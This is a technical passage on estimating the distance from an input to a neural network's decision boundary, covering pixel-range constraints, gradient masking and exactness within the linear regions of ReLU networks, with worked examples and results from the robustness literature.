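The distance formula ignores the 0-to-1 limits on pixel values. This matters most for L1, because the smallest L1 step puts the entire change on one pixel. No pixel can change by more than 1, so whenever the formula gives an L1 distance above 1, the corresponding step is impossible. An L∞ step of 8/255 pushes a pixel out of range only if that pixel is already within 8/255 of a limit.

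Take a three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a linear gap of 2 with gradient (5, 3, 1). In all three norms, the unconstrained step makes the first pixel negative. Clipping that pixel to 0 gives a valid image but leaves part of the gap open:

| Norm | Distance from the formula | Gap left after clipping | Distance within the range | Smallest valid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.53 | (−0.2, −0.33, 0) |
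| L2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | (−0.2, −0.3, −0.1) |
| L∞ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 | (−0.2, −0.25, −0.25) |

The last two columns come from projecting the image onto the part of the hyperplane that lies inside the box of valid images. Hein and Andriushchenko give an algorithm for each norm:

- For L1, sort the pixels by the size of their gradient entries. Starting with the largest, push each pixel to its limit until the gap closes, and move the last one only as far as necessary.
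- For L2, change each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry, stopping any pixel that reaches a limit. Increase the common multiplier until the gap closes.
- For L∞, change every pixel by the same amount t, or as far as its limit if that is nearer. Increase t until the gap closes.

Each algorithm takes on the order of d log d operations for d input values, about as many as sorting them. Unless the network is shallow, computing the gradients takes much longer.

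Sometimes no valid image closes the linearized gap. In the example, setting all three pixels to 0 lowers the gap by 3.4, so part of a gap of 4 would remain. The FAB attack, from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), handles this case by moving to the corner of the box nearest to the hyperplane, here the black image (0, 0, 0). It then linearizes the network again at a new point. Croce and Hein point out that DeepFool instead projects without the box constraint and clips the result.

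The pixel range can also change which rival class is nearest, because the smallest perturbation that reaches a class may push pixels out of range. Hein and Andriushchenko solve the constrained problem for every rival and take the smallest distance, which is exact for a linear classifier. FAB chooses a rival using the unconstrained ratio and applies the pixel limits only to that rival. This saves computation, but a single FAB step may target a rival that is not the nearest within the pixel range.

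In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein study how the pixel range affects L1 attacks with a fixed budget ε. The best step would change only one pixel if values were unlimited, but within the range it moves pixels to their limits one after another, in order of gradient size, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's method. If pixel values are uniformly random, each pixel has half a unit of room on average, and Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes more than 2ε pixels on average for realistic budgets. At the usual radius of 12, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Real pixel values are not uniformly random, so the count will vary with the image, but an L1 perturbation of this size must change at least 12 values.

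### Why L0 falls outside the formula

Some attacks minimize the number of input values that change, regardless of the size of each change. This count is often called the L0 norm, but it is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation doubles its length in any norm but does not change the count. The distance formula depends on length scaling with the perturbation. Along a fixed direction, a linear gap shrinks in proportion to the length of the step, so the formula can divide by a well-defined rate per unit of length. L0 has no such rate and no dual norm.

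Without a pixel range, the L0 distance to a linear boundary is always 1, because a large enough change to any one value with a nonzero gradient entry closes the gap. With a pixel range, the distance becomes informative but requires a different calculation. The most each pixel can contribute is the size of its gradient entry multiplied by the room it has to move in the helpful direction. The L0 distance is the number of pixels needed to cover the gap, taking the largest products first. In the three-pixel example, the products are 1, 1.5 and 0.9, so closing the gap of 2 takes two pixels. The second pixel comes first because it has more room, whereas the L1 method starts with the first pixel because its gradient entry is larger.

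## Choosing the scores and classes, and handling small gradients

The one-step estimate depends on the size and slope of the scores at x, so two sets of scores can agree on the class of every input, and therefore have the same decision boundary, but give different estimates.

### Same boundary, different estimates

Let g be a logit gap and let φ be an increasing function with φ(0) = 0. The transformed gap h = φ(g) has the same sign as g at every input, so its boundary is the same. By the chain rule, its gradient is φ′(g)∇g, and the estimate becomes

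φ(g) / (φ′(g) ‖∇g‖).

Applying a function φ with φ(0) = 0 to the gap g multiplies the original estimate by φ(g) / (g φ′(g)). For the linear function f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (2, 1), the gap is 5, the gradient norm is 5 and the true distance is 1. Cubing the gap changes the estimate to 125 / (75 × 5), or one third. A function that flattens out as g grows makes the estimate too large instead. If φ has a positive slope at zero, the factor approaches 1 near the boundary. The cube has zero slope at zero, so its estimate stays at a third of the original however close the input is to the boundary.

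Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant does not change the estimated distance, because the constant cancels. Replacing logits with log-probabilities does not change it either. The log-probability of class k is z_k minus a term that is the same for every class, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the logit gap.

Probabilities themselves do change the estimate. With two classes, the difference between the softmax probabilities is tanh(g/2), and its slope with respect to g is 1 / (2 cosh²(g/2)). The quotient is then

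2 sinh(g/2) cosh(g/2) / ‖∇g‖ = sinh(g) / ‖∇g‖,

which is the logit-based estimate multiplied by sinh(g)/g.

| Logit gap | Probability of the predicted class | sinh(g)/g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1,101 |

Multiplying the logits by 10 would take an input from the second row to the last row. The boundary would not move, but the probability-based estimate would become more than 900 times as large.

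With more than two classes, using probabilities can also change which rival class appears nearest. In the linear classifier with four classes, logits give the exact distances to B, C and D, which are 1, 1.1 and 2. Softmax probabilities give 5.19, 5.77 and 3.17. The smallest of these is more than three times the true distance to the decision boundary, and it is for D, a class the classifier never predicts.

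Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020), in *FaiR-N*, argue that the choice matters little near the boundary. They trained two-class networks on records about people, such as income and credit data. They wanted people who receive an unfavourable decision to be equally far from a favourable one, on average, whatever their group. Starting from the probability-based quotient, they derived an expression equal to sinh(g)/‖∇g‖ and concluded that it is close to the logit gap alone, |g|, when g is small.

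This argument is partly correct. For small g, sinh(g) is close to g, so the probability-based and logit-based quotients agree. But dropping the denominator as well requires a gradient norm of 1. The proof gets this value by setting the slope of the softmax output to 0.25 at the boundary, but that is the slope with respect to the logit gap. The slope with respect to the input is 0.25 ‖∇g‖. For the function f above, the logit gap without the denominator is five times the distance at every input, even right next to the boundary.

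The bare gap still worked as a training signal. On a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, Sharma and colleagues used a separate search in input space to compare men's and women's average distances to the boundary. The difference was 0.68 for an ordinary network with two hidden layers, 0.06 after training with the bare gap and 0.03 after training with the probability-based quotient. Training took 324 seconds with the bare gap and 472 with the quotient. Making two group averages equal is easier than measuring either of them, because an error that multiplies both by the same factor doesn't change whether they are equal.

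### Which rival classes to include

One forward pass gives every logit, but a backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. The full minimum over K classes therefore takes K − 1 backward passes, one for each gap. There are two common ways to save computation. One is to use only the m rivals with the highest logits. The other is to treat the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival as a single function:

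G(x) = z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x).

| Rivals | Backward passes | With 1,000 classes | Estimate in the four-class example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | K − 1 | 999 | 1 |
| Top two by logit | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top one by logit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum as one function | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Leaving out classes can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, because the estimate is the minimum over the classes included. The top two classes are enough in this example, where B has the second-highest logit, but the attacks by Melamed and colleagues succeeded against classes ranked as low as 52nd.

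The single function G describes the boundary correctly. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines the boundary of a class as the set where one function, the logit margin, equals zero. At x, however, the gradient of G is the gradient of the gap over the runner-up, so the one-step estimate is the same as for the runner-up alone and ignores how quickly the gaps to other classes shrink.

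The two differ once the input moves. In the four-class example, the step towards D's hyperplane is 2 units long, but B's score reaches A's after 1 unit. A search that follows G along this line stops there, while one that follows only the gap over D continues past that point.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this choice on gradient-line distances. They either ran one search per rival and kept the shortest distance, or ran a single search on G:

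| Dataset | Classes | One search per rival | Single search on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 3.67 | 4.89 |

The single search gave an average distance 33% longer on traffic signs, where there were the most classes it could miss. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was very slightly shorter before rounding, which is possible because the search stops at a tie with any class. These figures don't give the error of a one-step estimate that uses only the runner-up, since that estimate never checks where the line crosses the boundary.

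For their large-margin loss, Elsayed and colleagues used all nine rival classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only the highest-scoring rival on ImageNet, where using more classes took more computation without improving performance. That is a good reason to use one rival in training, but it is little evidence about how accurate the distances are.

The loss also combined the rivals' penalties differently on the two datasets. On MNIST, the loss for an image was the largest of the nine rivals' penalties, so it depended only on the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, it was the sum of the penalties, so every rival whose boundary was closer than the target distance added to the loss.

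### Misclassified inputs

A gap measured from the predicted class is never negative, so the estimate does not show whether the prediction is right. Training losses usually replace the predicted class with the true class y and keep the sign:

signed estimate for rival k = (z_y(x) − z_k(x)) / ‖∇z_y(x) − ∇z_k(x)‖_q.

Elsayed and colleagues penalize an input by max(0, γ − d), where d is the signed distance estimate and γ is the target margin. With γ = 1, a correctly classified input 0.4 from the boundary has d = 0.4 and a penalty of 0.6. A misclassified input at the same distance has d = −0.4, so its penalty is 1.4.

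With more than two classes, negative values are harder to interpret. A correctly classified input changes class once any other class scores higher than the true class, but a misclassified input becomes correct only when the true class scores higher than all the others. Suppose the true class at (2, 1) in the four-class example is D. The signed estimate is −2 because the hyperplane where D ties with A is at distance 2. But D doesn't have the highest score anywhere, so no perturbation would correct the prediction. Even for a linear classifier, the size of a negative estimate is only a lower bound on the distance to the region where the classifier predicts the true class.

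Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used signed distance estimates to predict how far accuracy falls from training data to test data. They compared the true class with the highest-scoring other class. In their main analysis they discarded misclassified training points, partly so that they could take logarithms of the distances. Averages that leave out negative values are not comparable with averages that include them, particularly for networks that make many mistakes.

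### When the gradient is close to zero

If x is on a flat spot, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate can be enormous even when the boundary is near. Take a classifier with one input value and the gap g(x) = 1 − x⁴, which has its boundary at −1 and 1:

| x | Gap | Size of the slope | One-step estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.5 |
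| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 250 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Elsayed and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to the denominator. This prevents division by zero, but at x = 0 it gives an estimate of one million. The constant has almost no effect unless the gradient norm is close to 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is no longer useful there. A larger constant would lower the extreme values but would make the result depend on the scale of the logits.

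They also clip the loss at a threshold to keep training stable when the denominator is small. Only misclassified inputs need clipping, because their penalty has no upper limit, while the penalty for a correctly classified input can't exceed γ. If the gradient is small at a correctly classified input, the estimated distance is far above the target, so the penalty is zero and training does nothing to move the boundary away from that input.

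Flat spots have several causes, including inactive ReLU units and saturated sigmoid units, whose output barely changes with their input. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme example, in which a staircase function in front of an ordinary network rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Images stored with 8 bits per value already consist of such multiples, so their predictions do not change. But the staircase has zero slope almost everywhere, so the whole network does too. Replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps makes the function continuous, but its slope is still zero at most pixel values.

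Goodfellow criticized CLEVER, a robustness score computed by sampling gradients at random points around x and dividing the logit gap by an estimate of the largest gradient norm nearby. If every sampled gradient is zero, the score indicates an extremely robust network without any warning, so a user cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed. Goodfellow calls this gradient masking, a term for any defence that works by making gradients useless to an attacker.

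Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that their score is partly protected against gradient masking. It uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and it samples many points, so a small flat region around x is unlikely to affect all of them. For a rounding step, they compute the gradient as if the step had a slope of 1. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with the runner-up as the target class. The average score was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 after reducing each colour value to 3 bits and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so masking did not inflate it.

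This remedy requires knowing which part of the network hides the gradient. Otherwise, Goodfellow's objection about silent failure still applies. The one-step estimate is more vulnerable to hidden gradients than CLEVER because it uses a single gradient, although it can use the same substitute slope. But CLEVER tends to give low values because it divides by the largest gradient norm sampled nearby. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score for the runner-up class was 0.024, while a strong attack needed an average perturbation of 0.101.

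### Raising the estimate without moving the boundary

Training can improve a loss that rewards a large quotient by pushing the boundary away from the data, or by flattening the function at the data without moving the boundary. For example, suppose a network has one input value, training points at −1 and 1, and a gap of tanh(ax) between two classes. For every positive a, the boundary is at 0 and both points are 1 unit away. The estimate at each point is sinh(2a)/(2a), which is 1.81 for a = 1, 33.6 for a = 3 and 1,101 for a = 5. Softmax causes the same kind of distortion, but here it arises inside the network, so using logits does not prevent it.

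Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they compute each update to the weights, and recalculate it on the next forward pass. They did this to save memory and computation, and it made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. It also removes the direct reward for shrinking the gradient. But in the tanh example, the numerator also grows with a, so an update aimed only at increasing the numerator would still flatten the function.

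Hidden-layer margins, which measure how far a layer's output would have to move to change the prediction, have another problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant rescales these distances but leaves a ReLU network's predictions unchanged. They correct for this by dividing each distance by a measure of how widely the layer's outputs vary over the training set. Distances at the input do not need this correction, because changing the weights does not rescale the images.

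Evidence that margin training exploits flat spots in practice is indirect. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues set γ to between 5,000 and 20,000 and used the same value at the input and at the hidden layers. The average estimated distance at the input was about 100 on test images, compared with about 70 for a network trained with cross-entropy. The meaning of these estimates depends on the norm and the pixel scale. In L2, with pixel values between 0 and 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart, so both averages would be too large to be real distances. Margin training could not be the only cause, because the cross-entropy network was trained without it.

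Their attack results suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. When they attacked MNIST networks with images made to fool a separate cross-entropy network, the best margin-trained network kept 90% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1, compared with 67% for one trained with cross-entropy. Such attacks do not use the target network's gradients, so flat gradients cannot explain the difference. But the attacks are fairly weak, and they do not show whether the true distances grew as much as the estimates.

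Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, provides clearer evidence that training can produce masked gradients, although none of the networks trained on the quotient itself. Gomes attacked CIFAR-10 networks with single-step FGSM, with PGD, which takes many small gradient steps within the same budget, and with AutoAttack. These are the accuracies at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
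|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% |
| On FGSM examples of size 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% |
| On PGD examples of size 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| With a strong penalty on the input gradients | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but PGD succeeded against it every time. Training had made the gradient at the image unreliable without making the network robust. Gomes found similar signs of gradient masking in two of eleven published defences.

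The gradient penalty is the closest of these methods to training on the quotient, because it directly reduces the denominator. Gomes considered it especially likely to cause masking, but the network trained with it had 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Smaller gradients therefore brought some real robustness, but accuracy on clean images fell by 34 percentage points.

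Masking can produce a steep slope instead of a flat spot. When Gomes followed the gradient away from the image in masked networks, the loss rose sharply and then fell rapidly. Such a steep slope tends to make the one-step estimate too small. For trained networks in general, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports both large overestimates and large underestimates, while *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports mostly underestimates.

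Overestimates are the easier error to detect. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation shorter than the estimate, the estimate is too high.

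## ReLU networks: exact inside one linear region

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each flat-sided region of inputs and jumps to a different constant at the region's edge. Within one region the network is a linear classifier, so the one-step estimate is exact if the region around x is large enough, which is rarely the case in trained networks.

### From on/off states to one affine map

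Take a network with one hidden layer:

z(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The entries of W₁x + b₁ are the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies a positive pre-activation by 1 and a negative one by 0. Let S₁ be the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros at x. Then ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = S₁(W₁x + b₁), and

z(x) = W₂S₁W₁ x + (W₂S₁b₁ + b₂).

As long as no unit changes state, S₁ is constant and the logits are an affine function of x, meaning a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. In a deeper network, fixing the first layer's states makes the second layer's pre-activations affine in x, fixing the second layer's states does the same for the third layer, and so on up to the logits. With two hidden layers, the matrix multiplying x is W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁.

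Backpropagation computes the same product, because the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The gradient of z_k is row k of the slope matrix, so ∇g_k is row c minus row k. The gradient at x is therefore the slope of the gap everywhere in the region.

The full list of on/off states at x is its activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each unit adds one linear inequality, which requires its pre-activation to keep its sign. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) shows that the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the maximum number of linear regions typically grows exponentially with the input dimension and the number of layers.

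A network with one input value and two hidden units shows how this works. Suppose that the gap between its two classes is

f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1).

| Region | Units that are on | f(x) in the region |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | None | 2 |
| x from 0 to 1 | First | 2 − x |
| x above 1 | Both | 5 − 4x |

Only the last of these functions reaches zero inside its own region, so the decision boundary is the single point x = 1.25.

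### Which layers keep the network piecewise affine

A convolution applies the same weights at every position in an image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix with many repeated entries. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats it as an ordinary weight matrix. Average pooling is linear, and a skip connection adds two affine functions, which gives another affine function. Batch normalization is also affine at inference time, when it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation. It is not affine during training, because it calculates both from the current batch.

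Max-pooling passes on the largest value in a group. It is linear as long as the same entry stays largest, so the network remains piecewise affine, but each region has extra edges where two entries in a group tie. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) suggest avoiding these extra edges by using average pooling or convolutions with larger strides.

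GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, so its slope changes continuously. Softmax attention averages vectors using weights that are exponential functions of the input. Networks with these components, including most transformers, generally have no regions where the gradient is constant, so the exactness results below do not cover them.

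### When the estimate equals the true distance

For any network, the one-step estimate is the exact distance from x to the boundary of the linear classifier that matches the network at x. For a ReLU network, this classifier extends the affine map of x's linear region to the whole input space, so it agrees with the network throughout that region.

Croce and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the true distance if the ball of that radius around x stays inside the region. The network and its affine extension are identical in that ball. The extension's nearest tie to x is at the foot point, on the surface of the ball, so the network's nearest tie is there too. The ball must be defined in the same norm as the perturbation.

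When the foot point lies in the region, it is a real boundary point, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true distance. The estimate can still be too large, because another region may contain a closer boundary point. For example, the gap 2 − ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(−x) is 2 − x for positive x. At x = 0.5, the foot point is therefore 2, in the same region, and the estimate is 1.5. For negative x the gap is 2 + 5x, which reaches zero at −0.4, so the true distance is 0.9.

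When the foot point is outside the region, the estimate can be too high or too low. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the nearest boundary point of a ReLU network can also lie on a fold where two flat pieces of boundary meet. For example, if the gap is 1 − x₂ + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), where x₂ reaches the output through a skip connection, the boundary is a V with its tip at (0, 1). From (0.2, 0), the L2 estimate is 0.85, but the foot point is on the other side of the fold, where the gap is still 0.8. The nearest boundary point is the tip, 1.02 away.

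### The distance to the region's edge

To check whether the ball fits, apply the distance formula to the hidden units. Inside the region, the pre-activation h_u of each unit u is affine, so it reaches zero on a hyperplane whose distance is known. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the region's edge:

edge distance = min over units u of |h_u(x)| / ‖∇h_u(x)‖_q.

Units with a zero gradient can be ignored, because their pre-activations are constant in the region. For a unit in a deeper layer, the hyperplane may be wrong outside the region, where earlier units have changed state. The nearest hyperplane is always a true boundary of the region, since no unit changes state between the input and that hyperplane.

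Croce and colleagues combine the two distances into a guarantee that holds for every L_p norm. If the one-step estimate is no larger than the edge distance, it is the true distance. Otherwise, the edge distance is a lower bound on the true distance. In either case,

true distance ≥ min(edge distance, one-step estimate).

This guarantee needs only quantities at x, because the gradients are constant within the linear region, whereas Hein and Andriushchenko's requires the largest gradient norm in a ball around x.

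For the function f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1), the units switch at 0 and 1, so the edge distance is the distance to the nearer of those two points:

| x | One-step estimate | Edge distance | Guaranteed lower bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

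At 1.2, the edge distance proves that the estimate is exact. At 1.1, the estimate is still exact, but the test cannot confirm it because the interval of radius 0.15 around 1.1 extends down to 0.95, in the next region. The gap stays positive there, but the test does not check this. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

At x = 0.5, the local function 2 − x would reach zero at x = 2, but the actual gap falls four times as fast after x = 1 and reaches zero at x = 1.25. Sokolić and colleagues prove that the change in a network's output between two inputs equals the average gradient along the segment between them, multiplied by the step. From 0.5 to 1.25, the slope is −1 for 0.5 units and −4 for 0.25 units, which averages to −2. Dividing the initial gap of 1.5 by 2 gives the true distance of 0.75.

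At −0.5 both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite. The gradient may also be zero at some inputs in larger networks. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss and found that the computed gradient was zero at many inputs far from the boundary. But these were gradients of the loss, which softmax saturation also shrinks, so they do not show how often the gradient of the gap itself is zero.

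### Searching the neighbouring regions

Croce and colleagues improve the lower bound by crossing the nearest edge. They flip the state of the unit that switches there, recompute the affine map and look for the decision boundary in the new region. The distance to the closest boundary point found so far is an upper bound, and the distance to the nearest uncrossed edge is a lower bound. The search can stop once the upper bound is below the lower bound.

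In the example at x = 0.5, the edges of the region, at 0 and 1, are both 0.5 away. Crossing the edge at 1 turns on the second unit and changes the gap to 5 − 4x, which reaches zero at x = 1.25, so the distance to the boundary is at most 0.75. The edge at 0 is closer than 0.75, so the boundary could be nearer on that side. Crossing that edge turns off the first unit and leaves a constant gap of 2, with no further edges, so the true distance is 0.75. In a deep network the number of regions to check can grow very quickly, and Croce and colleagues check at most five neighbouring regions.

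Crossing an edge doesn't change the slope of the output if every path from the switching unit to the output passes through a unit that is off. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish a linear region, which has one activation pattern, from a complete linear region, which has one gradient and may include several patterns. When neighbouring regions have the same gradient, the distance to the nearest edge can underestimate how far the linear approximation remains exact.

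In wide networks with random weights, a switch almost never fails to affect the output. Özkan and Hirsch (2026) show in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* that this can happen only if every unit in some later layer is off. A layer of n units with random Gaussian weights is entirely off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 64 units. Their proof does not cover trained weights.

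The edge distance takes more computation than the one-step estimate because it requires the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues avoid a separate backward pass for each unit by freezing the states at x, which turns the network into a linear one. They then run this network on an all-zero input and, for each coordinate, on an input with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the all-zero input's result from a coordinate's result gives the derivative of every unit with respect to that coordinate.

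On MNIST, an ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds. A step that used every unit's gradient took 312 milliseconds with backpropagation and 27 with the frozen network. For colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, with about 270,000 input values, Lee and colleagues judged that computing the edge distance would need a cluster of GPUs, so they sampled gradients near each image instead.

### Networks without bias terms

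If a ReLU network has no biases, the fixed vector in its affine map is zero, and every gap satisfies

g_k(x) = ∇g_k(x) · x.

As with a linear classifier without biases, the L2 estimate equals ‖x‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient, so it cannot exceed ‖x‖₂. By Hölder's inequality, the estimate in any L_p norm is at most ‖x‖_p. The true distance is also at most ‖x‖_p, because all classes tie at the zero input.

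In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) prove the identity for networks whose output scales in proportion to the input. They use it to explain why the gradients of robust networks, displayed as images, tend to resemble the input. In a bias-free network, the estimate can be close to ‖x‖₂ only if the gradient points in almost the same direction as the image.

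With biases, there is a second term:

g_k(x) = ∇g_k(x) · x + β_k, where β_k is the sum of each bias times the gap's derivative with respect to it.

This term is constant within a region. In the one-dimensional example at x = 1.1, the gradient term is −4.4. The output bias contributes 2 and the second unit's bias of −1 contributes 3, so β is 5 and the gap is 0.6. With this term, the L2 estimate can be as large as ‖x‖₂ + |β_k| / ‖∇g_k(x)‖₂. Etmann and colleagues count the means stored by batch normalization as biases, so a network with batch normalization still has biases even if its linear layers have none.

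Etmann and colleagues tested how much the biases matter in practice by training networks with increasingly strong penalties on the loss gradient. On ImageNet, the median size of ∇g · x rose from about 40% of the median gap to almost 100% as the networks became more robust. On MNIST, it began close to 100% but fell below 50% in the most robust networks. The bias-free limit therefore describes only some trained networks reasonably well.

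### How large the regions are in trained networks

Lee and colleagues measured edge distances for the 10,000 MNIST test images in a fully connected network with 98% accuracy. The median L2 distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two test images were in the same region.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found that the average edge distance depends mainly on the number of hidden units, N. For fully connected MNIST networks of several sizes, it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, this range is about 0.002 to 0.008. The distance rose early in training and then fell.

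A decision boundary can run through a region, as it does at x = 1.25 in the example, so the guaranteed bound needs both the one-step estimate and the edge distance. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the typical edge distance alone is a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs in the same region are unlikely to belong to different classes.

The decision boundary is usually much farther away than the edge of the linear region. Croce and colleagues tested two fully connected MNIST networks with 1,024 hidden units each. If Hanin and Rolnick's range applies to them, their average distance to the edge is between 0.0004 and 0.0015. A separate certification method showed that the average L2 distance to the decision boundary was at least 0.34 for the network with one hidden layer and 0.13 for the one with ten. The boundary would then be at least roughly 90 to 900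 times as far away as the edge. These figures come from different networks, possibly with different pixel scales, so they show only the order of magnitude.

Croce and colleagues also counted the test images for which the edge distance proved the L2 estimate exact:

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Training for large regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
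| MNIST | Ten hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | One hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| German traffic signs | Ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| German traffic signs | Convolutional | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ten hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0% | 0.09% |

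The last column gives results for networks trained with a penalty on images that are too close either to the edge of their region or to the decision boundary. On traffic signs, the penalty made the estimate provably exact for nearly every image in the fully connected networks. Test error also fell from 12.27% to 11.15% for the network with one hidden layer. But the penalty had almost no effect on the convolutional networks, which are closer to the ones people use for images.

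Enlarging the margin alone did not have the same benefit. When Croce and colleagues penalized only short distances to the decision boundary, the certified lower bound for the ten-layer traffic-sign network averaged 0.12, compared with 0.64 when they also penalized short distances to the boundary of the linear region. Larger regions also make exact verification faster, because fewer units might change state. For a convolutional network and 1,000 MNIST images, a solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes after ordinary training and certified about 1% of the images. After training with the penalty, it ran for 35 to 79 minutes and certified more than 99%.

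Even with larger regions, the guaranteed bound can be well below the true distance. These are average L2 distances for networks trained with both penalties:

| Network | Bound from one region | Bound after checking neighbours | Separate certification method | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
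| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For MNIST, the edge distance is less than a third of the distance the certification method can prove. The agreement in the last row is consistent with the estimate being exact for nearly every image.

Lee and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to have larger linear regions, without trying to move the decision boundary. The median edge distance rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 when accuracy fell by one percentage point. These distances are still small compared with the usual distance to the boundary on MNIST.

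Linear regions vary in size, and recent work suggests that training makes them smaller between classes, where the estimate depends most on their being large. Özkan and Hirsch counted how often hidden units switch along straight lines between held-out records in a breast cancer dataset. Training reduced the number of switches between records of the same class and increased it between records of different classes. A path from an input to the decision boundary is more like a line between classes, so it may cross more region edges than the size of the regions around the data would suggest.

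The distance over which the formula is exact depends on the region's shape as well as its size. An input in a long, thin region is close to an edge even if the region is large, so average volume can overestimate that distance. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compared four training methods on a toy dataset with two input values, and the ordinary supervised classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones.

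Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks typically violate the exactness condition, but argue that the estimate can still be approximately right if the affine map at x remains accurate as far as the decision boundary. Crossing hundreds of region edges adds little error when each crossing changes the gradient only slightly, or when the changes largely cancel out.

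## Why the estimate errs when the gradient changes

When the gradient changes between x and the boundary, the one-step estimate can have a length error, a direction error or both. The length error is the estimate minus the distance to the boundary along the gradient line. It can have either sign, because the gap may close faster or more slowly along the line than it would if the slope stayed the same as at x. The direction error is the distance along the gradient line minus the true distance. It arises because the nearest boundary point usually lies off that line, and it is never negative because no boundary point is closer than the nearest one.

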